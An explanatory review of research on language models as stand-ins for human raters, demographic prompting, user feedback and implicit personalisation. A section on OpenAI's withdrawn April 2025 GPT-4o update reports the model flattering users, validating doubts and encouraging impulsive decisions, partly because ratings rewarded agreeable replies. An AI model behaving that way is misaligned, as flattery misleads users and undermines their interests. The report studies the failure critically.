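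In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues tested language models as stand-ins for people in research on stereotypes. They compared 193 people's ratings of 50 groups, each defined by several characteristics, with ratings from five open models. The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than people did, and groups such as White heterosexual men more positively. The average distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times the distance between people's own ratings of different traits. How well the models matched people also varied considerably with the groups' disability, race, nationality, language and social class.

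The people in this study were rating groups, not speaking for them. Some may have hidden their prejudices, in which case the models' harsher ratings could be closer to what people privately think. The models' ratings would still be poor substitutes for the survey, because a researcher who used them would report ratings that people did not give.

Product tests have similar problems. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how AI agents performed on shopping tasks with simulated customers and with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers imitated speakers of AAL and Indian English least accurately. Real AAL speakers also had less success with the agents than speakers of standard American English, so developers who test only with simulated customers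 could overlook the users their product serves worst.

### When a surrogate is good enough

Surrogates predict the overall result of an experiment better than they predict individuals. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a study in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. In two large collections of experiments, simulated and human effect sizes correlated at about 0.85 and 0.5. The models tended to overestimate the effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that surrogates could recover an effect's direction, but not reliably its size or how it varied between groups.

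The 81% is less impressive because, in the same study, surrogates also produced a significant result for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. At those rates, if a researcher simulated 100 effects and half were real, about 40 of the real effects and 41 of the others would come out as significant. A significant result would therefore be almost no evidence that an effect was real. Some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect real effects, which would make the models look less accurate than they are. The models may also have been trained on the published results, which would make them look more accurate.

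Hullman and colleagues therefore accept language models as stand-ins for people in exploratory work, such as finding a confusing question or choosing which of several designs to try on people. A mistake there wastes some time, but researchers can catch it in the later human study. Suchecki and Florès would also allow comparisons of broad population groups, but not of people within a group. Hullman and colleagues want human data to confirm a finding about people, though researchers can combine those data with model answers using a statistical correction.

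*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* reaches a similar position. The six fallacies are equating word prediction with human intelligence, treating a model as the average human, assuming that a model explains human answers because it matches them, attributing human qualities to models, treating identities as fixed and innate, and replacing human evidence with model output. The paper still endorses using models for role-play and quick tests of hypotheses if researchers check the output against human data.

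That condition is hardest to meet where surrogates would be most useful. Wang and colleagues accept that a surrogate may be justified when a study would expose participants to distressing material or cost too much. Hullman and colleagues cite proposals to simulate small minorities and people who are hard to reach. But a researcher who can't survey a group can't check its surrogates either, and surrogates that work for one group may not work for another.

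Interviewing people first is a more promising method. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that built surrogates from in-depth interviews with 1,000 people. The surrogates matched those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This method avoids much of the guesswork about identity because each surrogate is based on what a person said.

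A surrogate's accuracy can be misleading. If 85% of people agree with a statement, a surrogate that always agrees will be right 85% of the time without identifying anyone who disagrees. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies in which surrogates built from detailed personal data had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the individuals they represented.

Readers of a survey also need to know whether its answers came from people. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), guidance from the American pollsters' association AAPOR, includes a checklist of required disclosures about the use of AI.

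Wang and colleagues also raise an objection that would hold even if surrogates were more accurate. They compare using surrogates to exercises in which sighted researchers wear blindfolds instead of consulting blind people, and to the long history of others speaking for disabled people. In terms of Coyne's three roles for annotators, an accurate surrogate could provide evidence of what a community thinks, but it could not give a decision that community's authority, because none of its members would have taken part.

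## Can a language model label texts as members of a group would?

Rating a text is a narrower task than speaking for a group and is easier to check. If group members have already rated some texts, a researcher can have a model rate the same texts and compare the ratings. Wang and colleagues found little misportrayal when models judged toxicity, but they used only three messages.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ran a much larger test in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They had 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, rate the politeness of work emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments, all on five-point scales. They also had 43,402 ratings of the same 7,210 texts from 971 American annotators who had stated their gender, age, race and education. (Pei and Jurgens had collected the politeness and offensiveness ratings.) From a single prompt, Occhipinti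 et al. recorded the probability that a model assigned to each of the five answers, and they compared this distribution with the distribution of a group's ratings.

### The earth mover's distance

An average can hide how widely a group's ratings vary. In one of the paper's examples, four men and four women rated a comment about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the men all chose the second or third point on the scale, while the women's ratings ranged from one end to the other. The paper's table also shows the predictions of Llama 3.1 70B.

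| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.50 |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 2.50 |
| Llama, no group named | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 3.47 |
| Llama, answering as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 2.45 |
| Llama, answering as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1.20 |

The *earth mover's distance* (EMD) treats each distribution as a pile of earth spread over the five points. It measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the share moved times the number of points it moves. To turn the women's ratings into the men's, half of them have to move one point (from 1 to 2) and a quarter have to move two points (from 5 to 3). The distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. In general, if P₁ to P₄ are the shares of one distribution at or below each of the first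 four points, and Q₁ to Q₄ are the same for the other:

EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

The largest possible distance is 4, so Occhipinti and colleagues convert it into a similarity score:

s = 1 − EMD ÷ 4

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the men's and women's answers in the example score 0.75 against each other. Telling Llama to answer as a man raised its match with the men from 0.76 to 0.91. Telling it to answer as a woman raised its match with the women only from 0.64 to 0.67. This was because it then assigned 84% to "not offensive at all" and nothing to the answer that one of the four women chose. Four people are too few to show that men and women in general differ over this comment.

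Having few raters also distorts the score. Suppose two groups have identical views, split evenly between 2 and 3, and a model predicts exactly that split. The model scores 1 against a large sample from the first group. If the second group has only one rater, that person's label is either 2 or 3, and the model scores 0.875. Texts in this study had six ratings on average, often with only one from a Black or an Asian annotator, so some of the apparent differences between groups come from the number of raters.

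### Whose ratings models match by default

When the prompt named no group, the models matched white annotators better than Black ones. The average gap was 0.089 for base models, which have had only pre-training, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which have also had post-training. To remove the effect of group size, the researchers repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. This mostly removed the gap for base models and shrank it for tuned models, though every tuned model still matched white annotators better.

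Averaged over the three tasks, the models were also closer to people with a college degree than to those with less education or a graduate degree. They matched men and women about equally well. Most base models were closest to the oldest annotators and most tuned models to the youngest.

This default varies by task. On offensiveness, the task most like content moderation, 9 of the 12 tuned models were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less. Nine of the 12 were also closer to white than to Black annotators, compared with all 12 on the other two tasks.

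The reward models that Yang tested on opinion surveys best matched Southerners and people with less formal education. This looks like the opposite result, but the two studies used different kinds of model, and answering a survey question about politics is a different task from judging an email's politeness. Yang's ranking by education was also much less consistent between models (a correlation of 0.42) than the ranking by income (0.91).

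Both studies also used the earth mover's distance, but it measured different things in each. Yang's survey groups were large enough to show how opinion divides, and a model with nearly even scores matches divided groups best. With one or two raters per text, as in the other study, the distance makes a model look closer to whichever group has more raters. Neither study supports a general claim that AI models agree more with people who went to college or with people who did not.

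*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with annotators from several world regions. In profiles based on three of its datasets, the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. With a fourth dataset, the closest groups varied by model. To find out whose judgement a model reproduces, a developer has to compare its labels on the task in question with those of raters from the relevant groups.

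### What naming a group does

Naming a group in the prompt is one way to try to correct the default. It improved the match with that group's ratings in 10 of the 11 base models, but in only five of the 12 tuned models. Five other tuned models got worse and two stayed the same.

For the tuned models, naming a group changed the match by roughly zero on average, but the effect varied by group. Naming white people, men, or people with a college degree or a high-school education improved the match slightly (by 0.009 for white men, for example). Naming Black people lowered it by 0.033. On offensiveness alone, the match fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian people, 0.074 for Black people and 0.087 for Black women. The last figure is equivalent to moving about a third of the models' probability one point further from Black women's ratings. On politeness, the match did not fall for any minority group.

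Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting helps majority groups and hurts minority groups. Their results support the harm to minority groups better than the benefit to majority groups. Education doesn't fit the pattern, since the match got worse for people with graduate degrees and better for those with a high-school education. The gains also depended on the prompt. When a second version had the model introduce itself to an interviewer as a member of the group, the tuned models matched all 16 groups worse, including white people and men.

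Larger tuned models matched people's ratings better overall, but across all 23 models, size was almost unrelated to the effect of naming a group. A model can become better at judging a text without learning how one group's view of it differs from another's.

Part of the problem is that naming almost any group pushes the ratings in the same direction. With no group named, the models rated the emails 2.5 for politeness on average, while people rated them 3.3. Naming a group usually raised the rating, which brought it closer to people's ratings. But for only 5 of 11 groups, the rating moved in the direction in which that group really differs from the average. The tuned models' offensiveness ratings also tended to rise, but this took them further from people's ratings.

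The match can therefore get worse even if a model adjusts its rating for the group by the right amount. Suppose people overall rate a comment 2.0 on average and Black people rate it 2.2. A model that starts at 2.5 and adds exactly 0.2 when told to answer as a Black person ends up at 2.7. Its distance from Black people's average rating has grown from 0.3 to 0.5.

Comparing the ratings for two named groups removes this general push. The table below makes this comparison using the paper's average shifts, converted to points on the five-point scale.

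| Difference in average rating | Task | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | Offensiveness | +0.28 | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| Black minus white | Intimacy | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Black minus white | Politeness | +0.12 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Asian minus white | Politeness | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Women minus men | Offensiveness | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.17 |

By this comparison, the tuned models capture more about group differences than the match scores suggest. They predicted almost exactly how Black and white people's ratings differ on intimacy, and how Asian and white people's ratings differ on politeness. But they exaggerated the difference between Black and white people on offensiveness by half. On politeness, they predicted lower scores from Black people than from white people, but Black people gave higher ones. The clearest case of a stereotype is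 probably their prediction that women find comments more offensive than men do, because the women and men in the data gave nearly the same ratings.

The researchers trace the uneven effects to instruction tuning. The evidence is fairly good because 11 of the tuned models have a base version with the same pre-training. However, the base models' gains reflect little deeper understanding. These models rated comments as too offensive to begin with, and naming most groups lowered their ratings, which improved their predictions regardless of the group. For instance, naming white people lowered the base models' ratings by 0.28 points, although white people's ratings were only 0.07 below the average.

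The study left out non-binary and Hispanic people because the data contained too few of them. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found that demographic prompting often fails for the groups it is meant to represent. Its framework uses human labels to correct the model's labels.

### More details about a person

A developer might expect a fuller description to work better than a single label such as "Black" or "woman". *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the demographic details available in five datasets, using five small open models. For toxicity, eight details, including age, religion and political affiliation, gave 255 possible combinations. The researchers measured how well the models agreed with individual annotators, using a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

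Four of the five models agreed most closely with toxicity ratings when the prompt contained one to three personal details. Mistral's kappa was 0.276 with no details, 0.323 with sexual orientation and political affiliation, and 0.271 with all eight. No model did best on any task with the full set of details.

But comparing the best small combination with the full set favours the small one, because there are 28 ways to choose two details out of eight and 56 ways to choose three, but only one way to choose all eight. The best of 56 results will usually beat a single result even if extra details do no harm. The number of combinations can't fully explain the pattern, since there are more combinations of four details than of any other number, and none of the models did best with four. Compared with naming no details, the full set was significantly worse on toxicity for one model (DeepSeek), significantly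 better for another (Qwen, which rose from 0.157 to 0.240) and not clearly different for the other three.

On other tasks, even one detail could lower agreement considerably. Adding race to the politeness prompts lowered kappa by about 0.10 for Llama (to 0.252) and by more than half for DeepSeek (to 0.101). On offensiveness, though, adding race raised Qwen's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256. The recommendation to use one to three details doesn't always hold, since DeepSeek did best on sentiment with five.

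Kamruzzaman and colleagues looked for properties of the human ratings that would predict which details help. How strongly a detail influenced people's ratings was not a reliable predictor. They also tested *learnability*, or how well a simple classifier could predict the ratings from combinations of words and that detail. On toxicity, more learnable details tended to help some of the models, but on offensiveness they were mostly the ones that did the most harm. The researchers explain this by *directional coherence*, meaning whether the subgroups within a category react to the same words in similar ways. On toxicity, race and sexual orientation were coherent by this measure and helped several models. On sentiment, gender had a coherence of −0.63, meaning words that pushed women's ratings up tended to push men's down.

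This explanation is doubtful. If women and men really reacted in opposite ways, telling the model the rater's gender should be especially useful. The negative coherence may also come from the method. For each word, the classifier learns a weight shared by everyone and an adjustment for each subgroup. When there are only two large subgroups, their adjustments around the shared weight tend to point in opposite directions. The researchers also acknowledge that the correlations for politeness and offensiveness rest on only five details each.

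The results from Occhipinti and colleagues suggest a simpler reason. If each detail shifts a model's ratings by an amount that has little to do with how such people rate, several details can add up to a larger error. Black people rated offensiveness 0.21 points above the average, and Black women rated it 0.24 points above. Naming Black people raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.32 points, and naming Black women raised them by 0.42.

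### Past ratings

A person's previous ratings predict their new ratings better than their demographics do. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 annotators across five tasks. One version received only the text. Another also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and a third received only the text and an ID number for the annotator. The number itself is meaningless, but it lets the model learn from that person's other ratings.

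The researchers first tested the models on new texts rated by the same annotators. Adding demographics improved the predictions slightly, and adding each annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding both was no better than adding the number alone. They then tested the models on annotators who were not in the training data. Demographics made almost no difference, so the models had apparently learnt very little about how groups differ.

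The small improvement in the first test came mostly from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics. The data on intimacy included only one Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education, so his demographics identified him as well as an ID number would. For annotators with common profiles, such as white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, demographics did not consistently help. A developer who saw only the overall improvement might mistake a model that had learnt how this one man judges intimacy for one that had learnt how Pacific Islanders do.

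The model with identification numbers was also better at predicting the spread of ratings for texts that people disagreed about. This suggests that in-group annotators could each rate only some of the texts, and a model could then be trained to predict how those same people would rate the rest. The predictions would represent only those annotators, not group members who weren't recruited, and the method wouldn't work for a person who has rated nothing.

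### When a model estimates better than people

Demographics may help to predict a group's average rating even if they are little help in predicting one person's. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the strongest case for using models to predict such averages. They asked a model what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic, rather than having it play a member of the group, and they asked human annotators the same question. Neither the model nor the annotators could see the answer, so the researchers treated both as estimators and compared their errors.

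They divide the error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + cV + (1 − c)V ÷ k

*Bias* is how far the estimates are off on average, V is the *variance*, or how much individual estimates scatter, and c is the *correlation* between different estimators' errors. Asking more people reduces only the last part. If everyone's guesses are too low, or if people make the same mistakes because they share a culture, some error will remain however many people a developer asks.

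For example, suppose human guesses are 5 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.1 between guesses. One guess will typically be off by about 30 points, an average of five by 17, and an average of ten by 14. Averaging more guesses cannot bring the error below about 11. A model with a bias of 15 points and a standard deviation of 5 will typically be off by 16, which is better than the average of five people's guesses but worse than the average of ten. Asking the same model again helps little, since it gives nearly the same answer each time.

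The main experiment used 120 online comments. More than 50 women, more than 50 men and about 15 non-binary people had rated each comment for themselves, and the share of each group that called it toxic served as the correct answer. For all three groups, one estimate from a GPT model had a smaller error than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many members would find a comment toxic. Their estimates were worse for groups other than their own, particularly when women estimated men's answers.

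Amin and colleagues attribute the last result to two errors that reinforce each other. An outsider may know an unrepresentative sample of a group's members and may also judge the comment by their own standards. If both errors lower the estimate, the combined squared error is larger than the sum of their separate squared errors. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't measure the two errors separately.

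A model's estimate was also about as accurate as the average of three to five members' verdicts, at least for women. This is a modest result, because a few yes-or-no verdicts are a very rough measure of a group's opinion. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, the average of four women's verdicts will typically be off by about 24 points, and the average of 50 women's verdicts by about 7. The model can therefore be about as accurate as the three members per post that *ModelCitizens* used, but it doesn't replace a proper survey.

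These findings are compatible with those of Occhipinti and colleagues. Predicting an average is easier than predicting a whole distribution, and asking for a percentage avoids having one imagined member speak for everyone. Chen and colleagues similarly got much better survey results when they asked models for probabilities. The comparisons also differ. Occhipinti and colleagues compared a model told to answer as a Black woman with the same model given no group, whereas Amin and colleagues compared models with people. A model could do worse when the prompt names a group but still do better than a human outsider.

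A low error doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the group, either. Suppose 60% of men and 66% of non-binary people would call a comment toxic. A model that estimates 63% for both is off by only 3 points, but it predicts no difference between them. Amin and colleagues therefore also tested whether estimators could predict which comments divide two groups, and in which direction.

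When people estimated the views of their own group, the predicted differences between men and non-binary people had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual differences. For three of the models, including GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, the correlation was between 0.05 and 0.08. Only GPT-5.1 with less reasoning came close to the human result. For differences between women and men, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.31 for the best two models and 0.27 for group members, but these gaps could be due to chance. Neither group members nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary people, who largely agreed with each other.

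More reasoning can make estimates worse because the model stops predicting the group's reaction and starts applying a definition of toxicity. In one case, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment that included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". It estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic, but the actual figure was 89%.

Models also tended to make larger errors about smaller and more specific groups. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, all 16 models made larger errors about college-educated women than about college-educated people overall, and still larger errors about college-educated Black and Latino women. Some of this increase probably comes from the data, because a narrower group has fewer raters, which makes its true percentage less certain. However, several models were more accurate about young men with little education than about young people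 in general.

Amin and colleagues would use models when the group is large and varied, when the budget covers only a few labels, or when the only available annotators are outsiders. They prefer group members when the group is small or close-knit and shares specific experiences, or when a decision needs the community's participation to be legitimate. Their results also support using members for any task where the developer needs to know how a group differs from others, not just how toxic most people would find a comment.

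## Is feedback from users themselves a better guide?

In-group annotators and language models can only estimate how a user would react. Developers can also learn from users themselves, whose corrections, ratings and behaviour after a reply each provide different information.

### Corrections, ratings and behaviour

Suppose a vegan asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe without mentioning their diet and gets a good one with bacon. An annotator would probably approve of it, but the user might ask for a version without meat, click thumbs-down or close the window.

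| Kind of feedback | What it reveals that an annotator can't know | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences and corrections | What the user wanted, and where the reply fell short | Mistakes the user didn't notice, and needs they didn't mention |
| Ratings, such as thumbs up or down | Whether the person who asked liked the reply | The reason, and whether the advice turned out well |
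| Behaviour, such as returning or quitting | Whether the person kept using the system | Whether they left satisfied or gave up |

Corrections contain the most detail of any user feedback. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good chatbot replies, for instance by reversing a cause and its effect, and had two models repair the 2,000 faulty versions. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of them unaided and 96% with a simulated user's correction. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 43% unaided and 78% with the correction. In a smaller test, a message that said only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised the rate by 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. The full correction raised it by 9 points for Gemini and 32 for Qwen.

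The simulated users were always right, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback. With 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the share of complaints that Gemini dealt with rose from 70% to 89%, and Qwen's share rose from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable because another language model judged whether each complaint had been dealt with. Human checkers agreed with its judgements only weakly (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

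Only 48% of the real feedback seemed to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest included personal requests, such as the one for a vegan recipe. If a developer trained one model on all of this feedback, the model could give vegan pasta recipes to everyone who asked for pasta.

Language-model judges often fail to recognise a useful correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real cases in which only the revision based on feedback had fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the user's request and both revisions, but not the complaint, and chose the revision based on feedback in 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's.

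*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) shows how much that missing context matters. The researchers had a stronger model replace replies that users had complained about, either by using the complaint or by starting afresh. A reward model scored the complaint-based version higher 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. Training on the complaint-based versions improved results on a benchmark of short questions, but not on one with longer, more complex requests. Corrections are useful evidence about one conversation, but it is less clear how much they improve a model in general.

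Praise is a riskier signal. Liu and colleagues found that it was rare and that it followed requests slightly more toxic than average. Some users were praising the model for helping with something it should have refused.

Choices between replies are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two replies they would rather receive, and later repeated 75 of the comparisons. They chose the same reply both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but the gap could be due to chance in so small a sample.

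### Users and outsiders on the same conversations

Few studies have users and outsiders rate the same chatbot conversations. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), Numaya, Moriya and colleagues recruited 39 crowd workers, who held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Half were about an emotional experience and half about a topic such as the piano. The workers rated their own conversations from 1 to 5 on measures including how much they liked the conversation and how closely the chatbot's style matched theirs. Three outsiders then rated each of 96 conversations as if they had been the user.

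The correlation between users' and outsiders' ratings of liking was only 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the others. For similarity of style, the correlations were −0.28 and 0.01. One user, who had told the chatbot about an upcoming move, gave the conversation the lowest possible score for liking, while the outsiders' average was 3.67.

Some of this gap is noise, because the outsiders also disagreed with each other. Their alpha was below 0.25 on every question. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.25, the reliability of an average of three is:

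3 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5

Even if outsiders judged exactly what users felt, the correlation could then be no higher than about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5). The measured correlations are well below that, but they are imprecise because there were only about 50 conversations of each type. The true values could plausibly lie between −0.1 and 0.4 for the emotional conversations and between 0.1 and 0.6 for the others. The study is fair evidence that outsiders are a poor substitute for users on questions of taste, but weak evidence of how poor they are. It didn't cover practical tasks, where outsiders might do better.

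Averaging ratings from several outsiders makes them more reliable, but more so for some qualities than others. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues had 124 crowd workers read 200 conversations about film recommendations and rate them from the viewpoint of the person seeking a film. One worker's rating of satisfaction had a reliability of 0.30, while the average of about five workers' ratings reached 0.69. For rapport and how human the recommender seemed, the averages reached only 0.47 and 0.41. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and several other qualities also rose and fell together, probably because workers based them all on one overall impression. The study had no ratings from the film seekers, so it can't show how accurate the outsiders were. The recommenders were also people rather than chatbots.

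Taking another person's viewpoint is hard. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators who compared answers on behalf of a fictional user found the task exhausting, and several skimmed the longest answers. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), crowd workers were often wrong when they predicted other people's answers to opinion surveys, and language models were about as accurate.

This is a problem for research on personalisation, which often relies on outsiders' judgements. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators saw only a marginal benefit in replies that five models had tailored to a user. But the annotators were not the people the replies were written for, so they may have missed the benefit.

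### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who gave each rating. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and included samples matched to the British and American populations. They first described themselves and their values, and rated how important it was to them that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" before continuing with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants explained what they had liked and disliked.

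Each rating is linked to a profile, so researchers can check whose preferences a result depends on. For example, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But samples of 100 people gave very unstable rankings, so some of these regional differences may be noise.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 Americans, with each panel choosing one model for everybody. All-white panels chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than representative panels' choices did, but suited non-white people less well. No model suited most people. When the most popular one appeared beside three others picked at random, Americans gave it the top rating 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

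The values participants stated in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. They may still have been consistent. Nearly everyone had rated factual accuracy as very important, so there was little variation in the ratings to correlate with their reasons, and an accurate reply may not stand out if the other three are accurate too. But a developer will evidently learn something different by asking people for general principles than by watching them choose.

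PRISM is closer to real user feedback than most annotation because people rated replies to their own messages. They were still paid crowd workers, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values or something controversial. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The models date from 2023 and had instructions to keep replies to 50 words. Outsiders did not rate the same conversations, so the dataset can't show how well annotators would have predicted the participants' ratings. Researchers could add outsiders' ratings at modest cost, since the conversations are public.

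### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

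A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user announces a plan to spend their savings on a doubtful invention. The primary signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the honest reply leads by:

0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.3 × w = 0.2 − 0.5w

The honest reply scores higher as long as the weight w is below 0.4. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

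Users' reactions also misled OpenAI before the launch. It tried the update on a small number of users, and their ratings, choices between replies and usage all looked good. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it. It later called this "the wrong call". In this case the employees, who were proxies, noticed something that the users' ratings did not show.

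The episode is good evidence that what people approve of in the moment can differ from what serves them well, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It has not reported results from training the same model without the ratings. The company still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

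Relying on paid raters wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used language models to look for inappropriate agreement in three preference datasets, including votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, and choices by Anthropic's crowd workers. In all three, the preferred reply was more agreeable on average than the rejected one. Three language models gave the same result, though their estimates of how common the problem was varied.

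In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might penalise advice that people come to regret. But if a developer measures satisfaction by whether people return, a model that makes users dependent on it will also score well. Asking people a month later whether the advice helped would be a more direct measure, although many wouldn't answer.

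### Guessing who the user is

A chatbot can also adapt to users without asking them questions, by inferring who they are from what they write. Researchers call this *implicit personalisation*. It saves users some effort, but it can lead the chatbot to assume that a stereotype is true of a particular user.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested this with 14,000 artificial conversations and three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). The simulated users belonged to 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. Each user began by either stating their group or giving only a greeting. Over the next six rounds, they asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people. Every message came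 from a template, so the researchers could change the stereotypes and keep the rest of the conversation the same.

To find out what the models had inferred, the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the user's group from a model's internal activity. They also measured which group the model assigned the highest probability when completing a sentence about the user. They then asked the model directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, for instance by requesting a story about a festival from the user's culture.

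When users had not stated their group, stereotyped topics strongly affected the probes' predictions of it, particularly for Gemma and Llama and for women, men, teenagers, and Asian and Hispanic people. After conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma predicted that the user was Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. But after one conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, Llama wrote a festival story featuring Korean street food and K-pop. Users would therefore learn little by asking the chatbot what it has assumed about them.

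Some inference from interests is reasonable, but one clue rarely justifies much confidence. Suppose 5% of users are Asian and they are four times as likely as others to name miso soup as a favourite food. The share of miso lovers who are Asian is then:

(4 × 0.05) ÷ (4 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 17%

Several independent clues could justify a much more confident guess. Each test conversation contained six stereotyped items, more than most real conversations would, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

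A guess that overrides what the user has said is harder to defend. When users stated their group at the start, the effect of stereotypes was smaller but didn't disappear. Gemma did worst. For Gemma, the probe predicted the stereotyped group more often (56% to 74%) than the stated one (24% to 39%) for non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. For Llama, it predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. In Gemma's answers to indirect questions, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points. Effects on the other models' answers were less consistent, so a wrong internal guess doesn't always change what the user reads.

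Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by adding the probe's weights for the stated group to their internal activity. By the end of the conversation, the stated group came out as the most likely one in more than 77% of cases, and for many groups in every case. Too strong a push, however, made the model answer with nothing but the group's name. The method also failed for users who had not stated a group. When the researchers steered the models towards "no information", their answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

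Chatbots can also infer a user's politics. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They either entered the opinions as custom instructions, which users write for ChatGPT to follow in every chat, or had ChatGPT save them with its memory feature. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

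When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended border security and church programmes to the user with Republican instructions, and renewable energy and universal education to the user with Democratic instructions. None of the four opinions in the instructions concerned immigration or religion, so ChatGPT was apparently treating the first user as a typical Republican, even though someone who supports gun rights may well want open borders. Its answers to questions about recent news and science showed no clear political pattern.

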